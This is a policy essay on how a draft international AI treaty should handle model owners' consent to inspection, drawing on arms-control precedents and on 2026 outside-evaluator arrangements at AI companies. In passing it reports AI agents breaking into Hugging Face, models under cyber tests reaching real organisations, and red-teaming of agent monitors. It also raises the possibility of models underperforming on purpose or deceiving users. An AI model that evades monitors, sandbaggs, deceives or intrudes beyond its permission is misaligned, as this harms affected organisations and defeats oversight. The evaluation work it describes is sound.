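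Scher and colleagues mention UNSCOM only as a precedent for using force against a state that does not comply, but it is also a warning about Article X of their draft. The United States secretly arranged to receive information from UNSCOM, and Iraq objected. Article X would make a similar flow compulsory, because the technical body must send all its information to the American and Chinese verification efforts, which build on the two countries' intelligence services. A state with a copy of a rival's model could search it for weaknesses and exploit them wherever the rival's army or banks used the same model. The consent rule would at least keep the model itself out of this exchange.

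### Why the biological weapons protocol failed

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no provision for inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme in breach of it. In 1995 the members began negotiating a protocol to add inspections. By the spring of 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a compromise text of about 210 pages. States would declare their most relevant laboratories and factories. A new organisation would visit a random selection of them and could investigate suspected violations. The host could shield secrets during a visit.

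American drug companies opposed routine visits throughout the negotiations on a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention. A firm may spend years developing a strain of microbe or the conditions for growing it, and an expert visitor might learn a lot from a sample or even from the arrangement of the equipment. On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told other delegations that the United States would not support the text and that amendments could not save it. He argued that the protocol would do little to catch cheats and would put confidential business information and national security at risk. The negotiations stopped the following month. At a conference in December, the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the meeting adjourned for a year. The convention still has no inspectorate.

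Commercial secrecy was only one cause. The Bush administration also distrusted several multilateral agreements and had military secrets to protect. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed that American agencies had been secretly researching defences against germ weapons, including work on a model of a Soviet germ bomb. European countries with large drug companies were willing to continue with Tóth's text, and the American chemical industry had supported the Chemical Weapons Convention, which includes routine inspections of private plants. So companies with secrets do not always oppose inspection, but when they do, and their government has its own doubts, they can help to defeat an agreement.

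AI companies would have more to lose than the drug companies did, because a state that received a model's weights would have the finished product, while a visitor to a vaccine plant might learn part of a process. Scher and colleagues expect powerful states to join only if the agreement serves their security and economic interests. This suggests that neither the United States nor China would sign a treaty that entitled the other to its companies' models.

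### The trade-off between transparency and security

Addressing either of Mahley's two complaints would have made the other worse, since inspections that were better at catching cheats would also have exposed more secrets. Coe and Vaynman's argument about arms control describes this problem in general terms: an agreement is possible only if the access inspectors need to detect cheating is no greater than the access the inspected state can tolerate before its security suffers too much. For the biological protocol, the American government in effect judged that inspectors would need more access than it could tolerate. Iraq had just lost a war and had little say in where its limit was set.

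For AI, both quantities depend partly on technology. Better tests could lower *a*, and protected hardware could raise *b* by letting inspectors work on a model they cannot copy. The consent rule does not change *a*. It reassures owners by removing the most damaging kind of access, so the technical body must find out enough by other means.

### Objections to the rule

One worry is that secrecy also protects cheats. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* partly answers this by pointing out that inspectors can presume a party that refuses to cooperate is hiding a violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation, and that a treaty can make the refusal itself a violation. This works against an owner who turns away the technical body, but not against one who turns away a foreign government, because the consent rule gives the owner a right to do so.

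Confidentiality can also make a refusal stronger evidence of cheating. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one state in ten is cheating, that 90% of cheats refuse an inspection, and that 45% of honest states also refuse because they fear spies. The chance that a refusing state is a cheat is 18%. If better protection of secrets cuts refusals by honest states to 9%, the chance rises to 53%. Iraq's case fits this pattern. It had weapons programmes to hide and was also right that foreign agencies were using the inspections to spy on it, so outsiders could not be sure why it obstructed inspectors.

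A second complaint, which is harder to answer, is that owners will be least willing to share the most dangerous models, the ones states most need to check. Those models are also the worst kind to copy, but most of the reasons given here are against holding a model, and supervised access avoids most of those dangers. Distillation and the loss of trade secrets remain risks, though limits on queries and notes could reduce both. The draft lets the owner refuse a state every kind of access, which goes further than those reasons justify. A better rule would keep the owner's veto over copies but let other Parties send experts to a supervised test once the technical body had found something alarming. Owners would resist this, and the biological protocol suggests that negotiators should take their resistance seriously.

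The consent rule cannot protect openly released models, and RAND says there is no value in securing particular copies of a model once the public has it. But the rule does no harm in their case, and it still covers models that their owners keep private.

New models under the 10^24 cap, which Scher and colleagues expect to be safe with current methods, may not deserve so much protection. They estimate that two openly released models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took four and five times as much computation as the cap allows. Running sixteen H100s for two years, which is enough to reach the cap, uses about 280,000 chip-hours and would cost $840,000 at an assumed rent of $3 per chip-hour. A rival government could pay for a similar run, though it would still need the data and the staff.

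Such models may not stay harmless, however. If methods kept improving threefold each year, a model trained at the cap two years from now would match one trained today with nine times the computation. The treaty restricts research to prevent this, but Scher and colleagues doubt that the restrictions would stop all progress. The technical body may also authorise some runs above the cap. RAND matches the level of security to the risk a model poses. A treaty could do the same by requiring consent for every private model, which adds little burden, and reserving SL4 or SL5 protection for models that are untested or that tests have shown to be dangerous.

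## How an owner's consent would be given, limited and refused

Article XIII of the MIRI draft lets a model's owner grant access to a foreign state but gives no procedure for doing so. An owner willing to admit inspectors would still have to settle who they are, what they may do with the model and what they may take home. Older arms control treaties have rules for most of these steps, but they nearly always require consent from a state, and the firm that owns the site has to accept that state's decision.

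### Who gives consent

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is the closest precedent for inspecting companies because it covers private chemical plants as well as military sites. It requires each member state to give access to inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and to pass laws that bind everyone on its territory. Each state also names a national authority to deal with the OPCW, and the firm depends on these officials during a visit. For example, guidance from India's National Authority CWC makes government escorts responsible for protecting the facility's confidential information.

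American firms have slightly more say. Under the 1998 act that applies the convention to them, the government must first ask the owner's permission. The owner may refuse for any reason, but this can only delay the inspection, because officials can then ask a judge for a warrant. Under the act, only the President can stop an inspection, if it might threaten national security.

The IAEA makes its inspection agreements, known as safeguards agreements, with states, and nuclear plant operators have no formal say in them. Missile manufacturers also had no formal say in the treaties between Washington and Moscow.

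Unusually, the draft treaty leaves the decision to the model's owner, but the owner's consent may not be enough. Scher and colleagues describe an American rule that treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner as an export, which needs a government licence. If the rule covered what inspectors would see, a company that agreed to a Chinese inspection could break the law by allowing it without a licence.

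A foreign inspection should therefore need the signatures of both the owner and its government. The owner's signature should bind every subsidiary that holds a copy of the model. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) point out in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that a developer could evade inspectors by finishing its work in an organisation not registered as an AI developer. A government could, however, withhold its signature to stop a company from proving that its model was harmless. Giving the government a short deadline to object, and treating silence as agreement, would reduce that risk.

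### Choosing the inspectors

The OPCW already treats silence as agreement when it chooses inspectors. It sends each state a list of names, and the state has thirty days to reject any of them. The state may also reject an inspector later, but once it has notice of a visit it cannot remove anyone from that team. In a challenge inspection, nationals of the accusing state and the suspected state may not join the team, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*.

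The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement requires a state's consent to each inspector. Many states have also accepted the Additional Protocol, a 1997 text that gives inspectors wider access. Under the protocol, a state that does not reject an inspector within three months is taken to have accepted them. In both cases the state can later withdraw its acceptance, and so weaken an inspection considerably without refusing it. In September 2023, Iran withdrew its acceptance of several of the agency's most experienced inspectors. The safeguards agreement allowed this, but the IAEA complained that the withdrawal seriously damaged its work.

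AI companies would have good reasons to object to some inspectors, because the people able to test a leading model have often worked for a competitor or may soon do so. OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave, and inspectors of AI models could do the same. But an owner should not be able to reject everyone skilled enough to find a problem. Each owner could instead be allowed to remove a fixed number of names from a list of approved testers without giving reasons. If an owner could remove ten names from a list of forty, it could exclude the people who worried it most, and a competent team could still be chosen from the other thirty.

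According to Chennery and colleagues, rival states have tended to inspect particular items in depth, while institutions have had broader access to whole areas. A model is an item, so a technical body that tested models in depth would be doing work that states have more often kept for themselves.

### The question, the place and the time

A state that requests a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention must name the rule it thinks the other state has broken and describe its evidence. Inspectors may collect only facts that bear on that concern, and they may not keep material that turns out to be irrelevant. An owner who consents to tests of a model needs to limit them to a similarly narrow question. The question "Can this model plan and carry out a cyberattack without human help?" limits what inspectors may try, while "How capable is this model?" would justify almost any test.

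The requesting state also draws a boundary around the site it wants inspected. The host may propose a different boundary, but it must include everything inside the original one. For a model, the boundary would be a list of versions, tools and records. The owner could add versions to the list but could not remove any that the inspectors had asked for.

Under the IAEA's standard agreement, a state can ask the agency to study especially sensitive design information on the state's own premises, as long as the information remains available for further examination. A model's owner could reasonably insist on the same arrangement for its weights. The inspectors would then have to trust the owner's computers or bring their own.

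Time limits can help either side. A chemical challenge inspection lasts at most 84 hours unless the host agrees to more. The host must grant access to the site within 108 hours of the team's arrival in the country. If the two sides still disagree about the boundary 72 hours after the team reaches the site, the host's proposed boundary applies. This favours the host but prevents it from using the disagreement to keep inspectors out.

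A limit of 84 hours would suit a well-defined test but might be too short for elicitation, since a team may need weeks to learn how to get the best performance from an unfamiliar model. Consent could instead limit the number of queries and the amount of computation. The owner would then know its maximum exposure and would gain nothing by working slowly.

### Managed access

Under managed access, the inspected side may shield secrets but must provide enough evidence to settle the question. The chemical convention gives examples of what a host may do, and most have a rough equivalent for AI. The equivalents in the table are inferences, because the MIRI draft does not go into this detail.

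| Measure at a chemical site | Equivalent for an AI model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sample analysis shows only whether listed chemicals are present | A test shows only whether the model passed a set threshold | Nobody learns of a near miss |
| Inspectors choose a random share of the buildings | Inspectors choose a random share of saved versions or records | The owner may leave some off the list |
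| The host covers sensitive equipment | The owner hides the model's architecture | The hidden part may explain the result |
| Only one inspector enters a sensitive area | Only one inspector sees the model's internal activity | Colleagues cannot check the finding |
| The host logs off its computers | None for the machines that run the model | The evidence is on those machines |

A state may shield secrets, but if it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the concern by other means, such as pulling back part of a cover or letting inspectors look into a room from the doorway. It may not invoke national security to hide a violation. Inspectors should start with the least intrusive method and go further only if they need to.

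Under the Additional Protocol, a state can similarly ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets, but the arrangements must not prevent the IAEA from giving credible assurance that the place contains no undeclared nuclear material or activity. Under the same rule, a model's owner could refuse to show the model's architecture and offer a test of its behaviour instead. If that test could not settle the question, the owner would have to offer better evidence. Wasil and colleagues suggest a comparable limit for data centres, where inspectors would see enough to rule out a forbidden training run but not exactly what the chips were doing.

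Both sides also need a record of the inspection. The owner wants to see every query so that it can check for distillation, but the inspectors want to keep their questions secret, because an owner who knew them could train the model to pass next time. The technical body could keep the full log under seal and open it only if one side complained, while the owner's machines enforced the limit on queries. Secrecy would be harder to keep on the owner's premises, where the owner might record the questions anyway.

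### What may leave the room

Some chemical inspectors send samples to laboratories abroad, but American law forbids any sample collected in the United States from leaving the country for analysis. Similarly, an AI model's owner could keep the transcripts and let inspectors take away only their conclusions. This would protect secrets well but prevent anyone else from checking the conclusions.

The precedent that Scher and colleagues cite for testing models went much further. Under START I, the nuclear arms treaty signed in 1991, each side had to broadcast the measurements its missiles made during test flights (telemetry) and hand over recordings afterwards. With limited exceptions, neither could encrypt the data. Scher and colleagues note that each side also had to supply any playback equipment and formatting information the other needed.

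START I is a poor match for Article XIII of the draft. Under START I, the side that owned the missile carried out the test and gave the recordings directly to the rival government, which could analyze them itself but never touched the missile. Article XIII normally offers states only a summary from the technical body, although the Director-General may release details if that might reduce the chance of human extinction. In an AI version of telemetry exchange, each owner would run an agreed set of tests and give the other side the complete transcripts. The rival would get plenty of evidence without even query access, but it would have to trust that the owner had tested the right model with enough skill.

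New START, signed in 2010, required much less. Each year the two sides agreed how many launches to share data on, up to five, and the side that launched the missiles chose which ones. An owner with a similar choice could hand over only the tests that made its model look safe. Satellites and radar let each government see most of the launches for which it received no data, but no one outside an AI company can count the tests it runs in private.

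An owner could also consent on the condition that the inspecting state not share the results without the owner's permission, even with its own AI companies or allies. Scher and colleagues mention that intelligence agencies commonly place this condition on partners to whom they supply information. If the technical body held the results, the condition would conflict with Article X of the draft, because the body must pass everything to the United States and China. The treaty would need an exception for anything an owner supplied under a consent agreement.

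### Publication, withdrawal and appeal

The Chemical Weapons Convention's Confidentiality Annex is as binding as its main articles, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*. Under the annex, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can publish general information about its work, but it usually needs the express consent of the state concerned to release anything more specific. After a challenge inspection, the inspected state sees a draft of the report and can identify confidential details unrelated to chemical weapons. The OPCW then decides whether to withhold those details from other states. This is a good model for AI because it would let the owner ask inspectors to remove a trade secret without letting it force them to remove a finding.

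Withdrawing consent is harder, because inspectors cannot forget what they have already seen. The main risk is that an owner will let a test begin and then withdraw once the results look bad. Consent should therefore last until an agreed test is finished, unless the inspectors break the terms or the test becomes dangerous. If the owner stops a test early, the inspectors should keep the results they have and report when and why the owner withdrew. An owner that had already given another state a copy of the model would gain almost nothing by withdrawing.

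The draft gives companies no way to appeal. Under Article XI, a state can raise a concern with another state, which must acknowledge it within 36 hours and respond within five days. A state that is still dissatisfied can go to the Executive Council. A company would have to persuade its government to complain, and inspectors might finish a three-day test before an answer came.

The chemical convention does somewhat better on leaks. It provides for a special commission to hear disputes between a state and the OPCW about breaches of confidentiality, though the OPCW is not liable for what its staff disclose. American law lets a firm sue its own government for some of the harm that international inspectors cause. An AI treaty could combine these ideas by letting an owner challenge a particular operation before an independent panel, which would rule within a day or two while the inspectors continued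 the rest of the test.

### Case by case, by licence or by duty

A treaty could apply these rules in several ways. Under the draft, owners would give or refuse consent case by case, which gives them the most protection and lets governments bargain. For example, the United States might persuade an American company to admit Chinese testers if a Chinese company admitted American ones. But an owner would normally have tested its own model before answering a request, so it could consent only when the results were good.

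Standing consent would be part of a licence to train. Before a run began, the owner would agree to let named inspectors carry out specified tests on the finished model. The owner would know less then about what the model could do, so it could not base its answer on the results. The draft comes close to this because it requires advance approval for larger training runs, but it does not make access for foreign states a condition.

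*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty along similar lines. Developers who use more than a set amount of computation to train a model would have to undergo audits of their models, security and management. A network of government AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development. The number of companies affected would depend on the threshold, which ranges from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP in the proposals for international agreements that the paper reviews.

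The policy researchers Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil argue that developers should have to provide evidence that their models are safe. Under that rule, an owner who refused a test would not get a licence, and nobody would have to decide whether the refusal was evidence of cheating. Governments can enforce licence conditions by making it an offence to breach them, as Australian law does for permits to produce certain chemicals (Australian Government, 2014).

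Licensing would not cover models trained before the treaty unless states also required a licence to run them. Whoever grants the licence may also demand too much. A Chinese inspector could refuse to approve an American company's training run until the company agreed to let Chinese officials query the model, so the treaty would have to specify which tests the licensor can require.

Under the chemical convention and the Additional Protocol, states must admit inspectors and can negotiate only how access is given. This is the best arrangement for checking compliance, because a host that objects to one method must offer another. It also requires the most trust in the inspectors. Companies would be more likely to accept this duty if the inspectors came from the technical body rather than from a rival government.

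A treaty could use all of these forms for different kinds of access. Owners would have to admit the technical body, with managed access to protect their secrets. Standing consent in the training licence would cover supervised tests by other states after an alarming result. Each copy of the model would still need the owner's specific consent.

### Challenge inspections under the draft

The draft has one procedure for inspecting a site that a state may be trying to hide. Under Article X of the November text, any Party can request a challenge inspection if there is credible information about dangerous AI activities. The Executive Council must approve the request by consensus, and the host Party must then give access within 24 hours. The host and the requesting Party must both approve the inspectors, and no Party has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

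Under the consensus rule, the United States and China, the two states most able to break the treaty, can each block an inspection on their own territory or an ally's. If China suspected a secret training run in Texas, it would need an American vote to send inspectors there, but the two countries could agree to inspect a site in France or India over its government's objection.

The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with the same problem by making inspection the default. A member state can demand a challenge inspection at any facility in another member state, declared or not, as the Center for Nonproliferation Studies explains. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members, or 31 of 41, vote against it within twelve hours. Neither the requesting state nor the suspected state takes part in the decision. In the earlier version of the draft treaty,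 on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, an inspection needs the approval of a majority of the fifteen-member council, so eight votes could send inspectors to the United States or China.

China could still respond to an American veto by refusing to sign off on American training runs. It could also rely on satellite images, financial intelligence and the other methods that Wasil and colleagues list as national technical means. These methods might reveal a hidden data centre, but they would show little about a model's abilities.

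The annual limit of 20 inspections is less of a problem, since New START provided for a similar number, 18 a year, according to Wasil and colleagues. But each side could begin those routine visits without a vote. Under the draft, the two powers might never use any of their 20 inspections against each other.

Twenty-four hours is short notice for a chemical plant, but it is long enough to move an AI model, since a connection of ten gigabits per second could send a two-terabyte model elsewhere in about 27 minutes. During the waiting period, the draft lets officials watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave. This is stricter than the chemical convention, which exempts people leaving, but the draft does not mention network traffic. An AI inspection should begin with an order to preserve records and, where possible, a block on outgoing connections.

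The treaty also leaves unclear what inspectors could do with a model they found. Article X gives them access to a site, but Article XIII denies states access to models they did not train. If the team included a Chinese official, an American owner could argue that the official may inspect the chips and read the logs but not query the model. The treaty should say that officials of the technical body may test any model a challenge inspection uncovers, and that the owner may negotiate only over how they test it.

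### What a refusal proves

In 1993, the IAEA asked to inspect two sites in North Korea that it suspected held waste from undeclared plutonium production. North Korea refused, saying they were military sites, and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The refusal was a strong warning because the agency already had satellite images and laboratory results that contradicted North Korea's declarations. If inspectors have no such evidence about an AI model, its owner's refusal is a weaker warning the more often honest owners also refuse.

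Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 owners receive a request and 50 of them are cheating. If 60% of the cheats refuse, and 20% of the 950 honest owners also refuse to protect their secrets, there will be 30 refusals from cheats and 190 from honest owners. A refusal would then raise the probability that an owner is cheating from 5% to about 14%, but most owners who refuse would still be honest.

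If safer procedures reduce refusals by honest owners to 2%, only 19 honest owners refuse. The same 30 cheats still refuse, so they make up about 61% of the 49 refusers.

An owner who refused would probably be cheating only if cheats refused more than 19 times as often as honest owners, because there are 19 honest owners for every cheat. If 60% of cheats refused, the refusal rate among honest owners would have to be below about 3%. Even if it were 2%, 19 of every 49 owners who refused would be innocent. A refusal would then justify closer monitoring or a second request on safer terms, but would be weak grounds for sanctions or for taking away an owner's chips, both of which the draft allows after a finding that a state has broken the treaty.

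Cheats would probably adapt once they knew that refusing looked suspicious. If only 10% of them refused, while honest owners still refused 2% of the time, the chance that a refuser was cheating would fall to about 21%. But 45 of the 50 cheats would then have to let inspectors in and hope to fool them, so the system's value would depend on how good the tests were.

These figures also assume that every owner receives the same request. Owners have such good reasons not to hand over their weights that refusing to do so reveals almost nothing. It is harder to excuse an owner that refuses a short test on its own premises by inspectors it helped to choose. After a refusal, inspectors should therefore keep offering less intrusive terms until the owner accepts or has no good reason left to refuse.

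### When silence gives bad news away

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that under some conditions nobody can gain by keeping quiet. Suppose five owners have models with danger scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and each can prove its score at no cost. If all of them stay silent, outsiders assume the average, which is 3. The owners with scores of 1 and 2 gain by proving them. Outsiders then know that the silent owners average 4, so the owner with a score of 3 speaks up. The remaining two average 4.5, so the owner with a score of 4 does the same. Only the owner of the most dangerous model is still silent, and outsiders can infer that its score is 5.

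This argument fails when disclosure harms the owner too much, so an AI treaty may still need to force some owners to admit inspectors. Suppose that letting inspectors in exposes trade secrets, and that this harms an owner as much as looking 1.75 points more dangerous. The owner with a score of 1 still discloses, because it gains 2 points. The remaining four scores average 3.5, so the owner with a score of 2 would gain only 1.5 points and stays silent. Four of the five owners therefore stay silent, including one whose model is fairly safe. Managed access helps because it reduces the harm from disclosure.

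The argument also requires outsiders to know that the owner has something to disclose. Ronald Dye, an accounting researcher, showed in 1985 that people can keep bad news hidden if others are silent only because they have no information. An AI company that has never tested its model for a dangerous ability can truthfully report that it has no results, and it may avoid testing for that reason. A treaty can prevent this by requiring owners to run certain tests or by having the technical body run them.

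Outsiders must also be suspicious enough of silence. In laboratory experiments that Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin published in 2021, people who received no information did not assume the worst as often as they should have, and those with bad news took advantage by withholding it. Professional inspectors may do better, but governments might not want to accuse an important trading partner for silence alone.

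Finally, the owners must want to look safe. Before the 2003 invasion, Iraq no longer had stocks of chemical or biological weapons, but it did not do all it could to prove this. The American-led team that searched the country afterwards concluded that Saddam Hussein had wanted Iran to believe he might still have them. A government that relied on military AI to deter its rivals could have the same reason to turn inspectors away, even if its models were within the rules.

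## Outside access to company models in 2026

When an AI company lets outside evaluators examine its models, a contract sets what they may see, for how long, and what they may publish. Until recently, evaluators mainly sent queries to a model from their own offices, but in the autumn of 2026 some began working inside the companies.

### Tests before a release

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 with query access to the finished model and to a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards. It could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which the model works through a problem before answering. METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report.

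OpenAI has also let some biology and cybersecurity testers use versions of its models with and without safeguards, so that they could tell whether a model was refusing a task or was unable to do it, as OpenAI explained in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Other testers could read the chain of thought, which may reveal that a model is deliberately performing badly.

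OpenAI also published parts of its contracts with evaluators. An evaluator needs written approval to publish anything, and the contract's terms and all output from an unreleased model are confidential. OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect secrets and correct errors. But a company acting in bad faith could use the same clause to suppress an alarming result, and the public might never learn that anyone had run the test.

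Outside evaluators have also often received only a model's final checkpoint, shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). By then a company may have been using the model internally for months. But OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside assessors of its o3 model had early checkpoints as well as the launch candidates. The developers participating in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* also provided their most capable internal models, whether or not a release was near. Those developers decided which non-public information METR could disclose.

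Governments have also obtained access by agreement. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), access to major new models before and after release. The UK AI Security Institute has similar arrangements. In September 2025, Anthropic reported giving both bodies several versions of its systems, from unprotected models to fully safeguarded ones. OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. Companies benefit from this kind of inspection, which helps explain why they consent.

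Sometimes outsiders review a company's experiments without running their own. Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025, it trained them further to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make them. Few outside groups had the equipment to repeat this, so OpenAI asked outsiders to check its methods and results instead. Their comments changed the final procedure, but they relied on records that OpenAI supplied.

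None of this requires the evaluator to have a copy of the model. METR's list of what it received for GPT-5.6 Sol does not include the weights. Not having a copy also limits the damage if someone breaks into an evaluator's systems, because a company can cancel a stolen access key but not a stolen copy. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, though only for public models.

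### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes a passage in which he says the evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Amodei immediately committed Anthropic to this, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it.

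At the end of the month, Anthropic, OpenAI and other large technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the voluntary accord, each company should "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. CNBC adds that questions about the auditors' funding, access and reporting remained open, so a company could honour the accord while giving its auditor very little access.

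On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The table compares three of these arrangements. The details of METR's access to Anthropic come from NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Transluce published its own terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The details for Apollo come from Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

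| Arrangement | What the evaluators get | What the company controls | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Company hardware, office space and internal systems for six people | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture are off limits | Anthropic cannot veto findings but can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months for six people, with selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI chooses which staff they meet and may withhold material to protect security or trade secrets | Two reports; OpenAI may redact secrets, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |
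| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, their raw chains of thought and many test transcripts | OpenAI approves the team and decides on any request for more access | OpenAI may request redactions; no results on internal-only models |

METR will also look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards a model for succeeding at a task. It will be able to sample checkpoints and records from the run. Goodfire will study models' internal activity during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, so its work is closer to consulting than to inspection.

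These pilots go well beyond query access, but they fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to meet other staff, that no standards exist yet for such work, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

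The rule about employees matters because inspectors often learn where to look from people who work at a site. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reports that two of them believe they were actually dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Either way, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor.

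Outsiders have already done some useful work on site. A METR employee spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, later did the same at OpenAI, with a similar result. Three weeks was enough because both exercises had a narrow target. When three researchers investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, they had only six days on site. Mother Jones reports that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than a person's.

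By the end of November, both companies had agreements with outside teams, and METR's team had started work at Anthropic. Transluce's six weeks begin in early December, so it cannot report results before mid-January 2027.

### Who pays the evaluators

Companies choose their own evaluators and sometimes pay them. Anthropic is funding the work of the consulting firm Accenture, and the two have run a joint business group since a December 2025 agreement, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that no one should assess a company with which they do other significant business, a standard Accenture would not meet.

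Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. METR has raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it does not need to please any one company to survive. Gyges still doubts METR's independence, because some METR staff have close friends at AI companies and METR shares a building with some of those companies' employees. He also objects that Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the officials whom regulators place in banks, but a bank cannot remove those officials.

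Both complaints are fair. Friendship might make an evaluator too lenient, but an evaluator from another country or profession could correct for that. The company's power to end the arrangement is harder to deal with because only a law or a binding contract can remove it.

### Publishing a conclusion without the evidence

Anthropic is developing three levels of access for outside evaluators, with more freedom to publish at higher levels. At the lowest level, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, works on these terms. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. METR has similar rights, along with employee-like access.

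In November 2026 METR published two reports from a project that began before the embedding programme. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from both. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

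Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That argument is reasonable, and an owner could make it about almost any evidence of how it trains a model. Readers learned that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, but they have to trust METR for much of the proof.

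The other report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), gives some grounds for that trust, because in it METR publicly disagreed with a company whose goodwill it depended on. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

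OpenAI's terms contain some useful safeguards against excessive secrecy. Transluce will publish a list of the access it requested and which requests OpenAI refused. It can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full report. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings.

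The ban on publishing results from internal-only models is a more serious restriction. If Transluce tested one released model and one internal model, and only the internal one deceived its users, the public report could truthfully describe a well-behaved model, while only the committee would learn about the deceptive one. The board could act on that information, but another state relying on the public report would be misled.

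### Anthropic's suspension of July 2026

On 23 July 2026, Anthropic stopped outside groups from running cyber evaluations of its models after discovering that models being tested had reached real organisations. It has since allowed the evaluations to resume. Anthropic said in a 31 August post that it had also paused some of its own higher-risk training for several weeks.

The reason was good, since another faulty test could have harmed someone outside the agreement. Anthropic also paused its own work, which makes the explanation more believable, because a company that only wanted to avoid scrutiny would have had no reason to slow its own training. But the company alone decided when to stop and resume the tests, and an evaluator halfway through its work could not have insisted on finishing.

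A treaty that let owners stop dangerous tests would need a safeguard against false alarms. The treaty could require the owner to preserve the model and its records, explain the danger to the technical body within a day, and offer another way to run the test, such as on an isolated network. If the danger came from faulty test equipment, the suspension should end once the inspectors had replaced the equipment.

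### What European law can demand

Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose AI model, one that can perform many different tasks, without the owner's consent. The Commission may do this if a company's documents are not enough to show whether it has obeyed the Act, or to investigate a "systemic risk", a large-scale danger that the Act associates with the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, ten times the level at which the MIRI draft would ban new training.

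The Commission can request access through an API or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". This wording clearly covers query access and probably some forms of supervised access. The article does not mention weights. The Commission could argue that a copy of them is an appropriate technical means, but a company would have a strong counterargument if the same test could run on its own servers. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the work, and the Act requires it to protect trade secrets.

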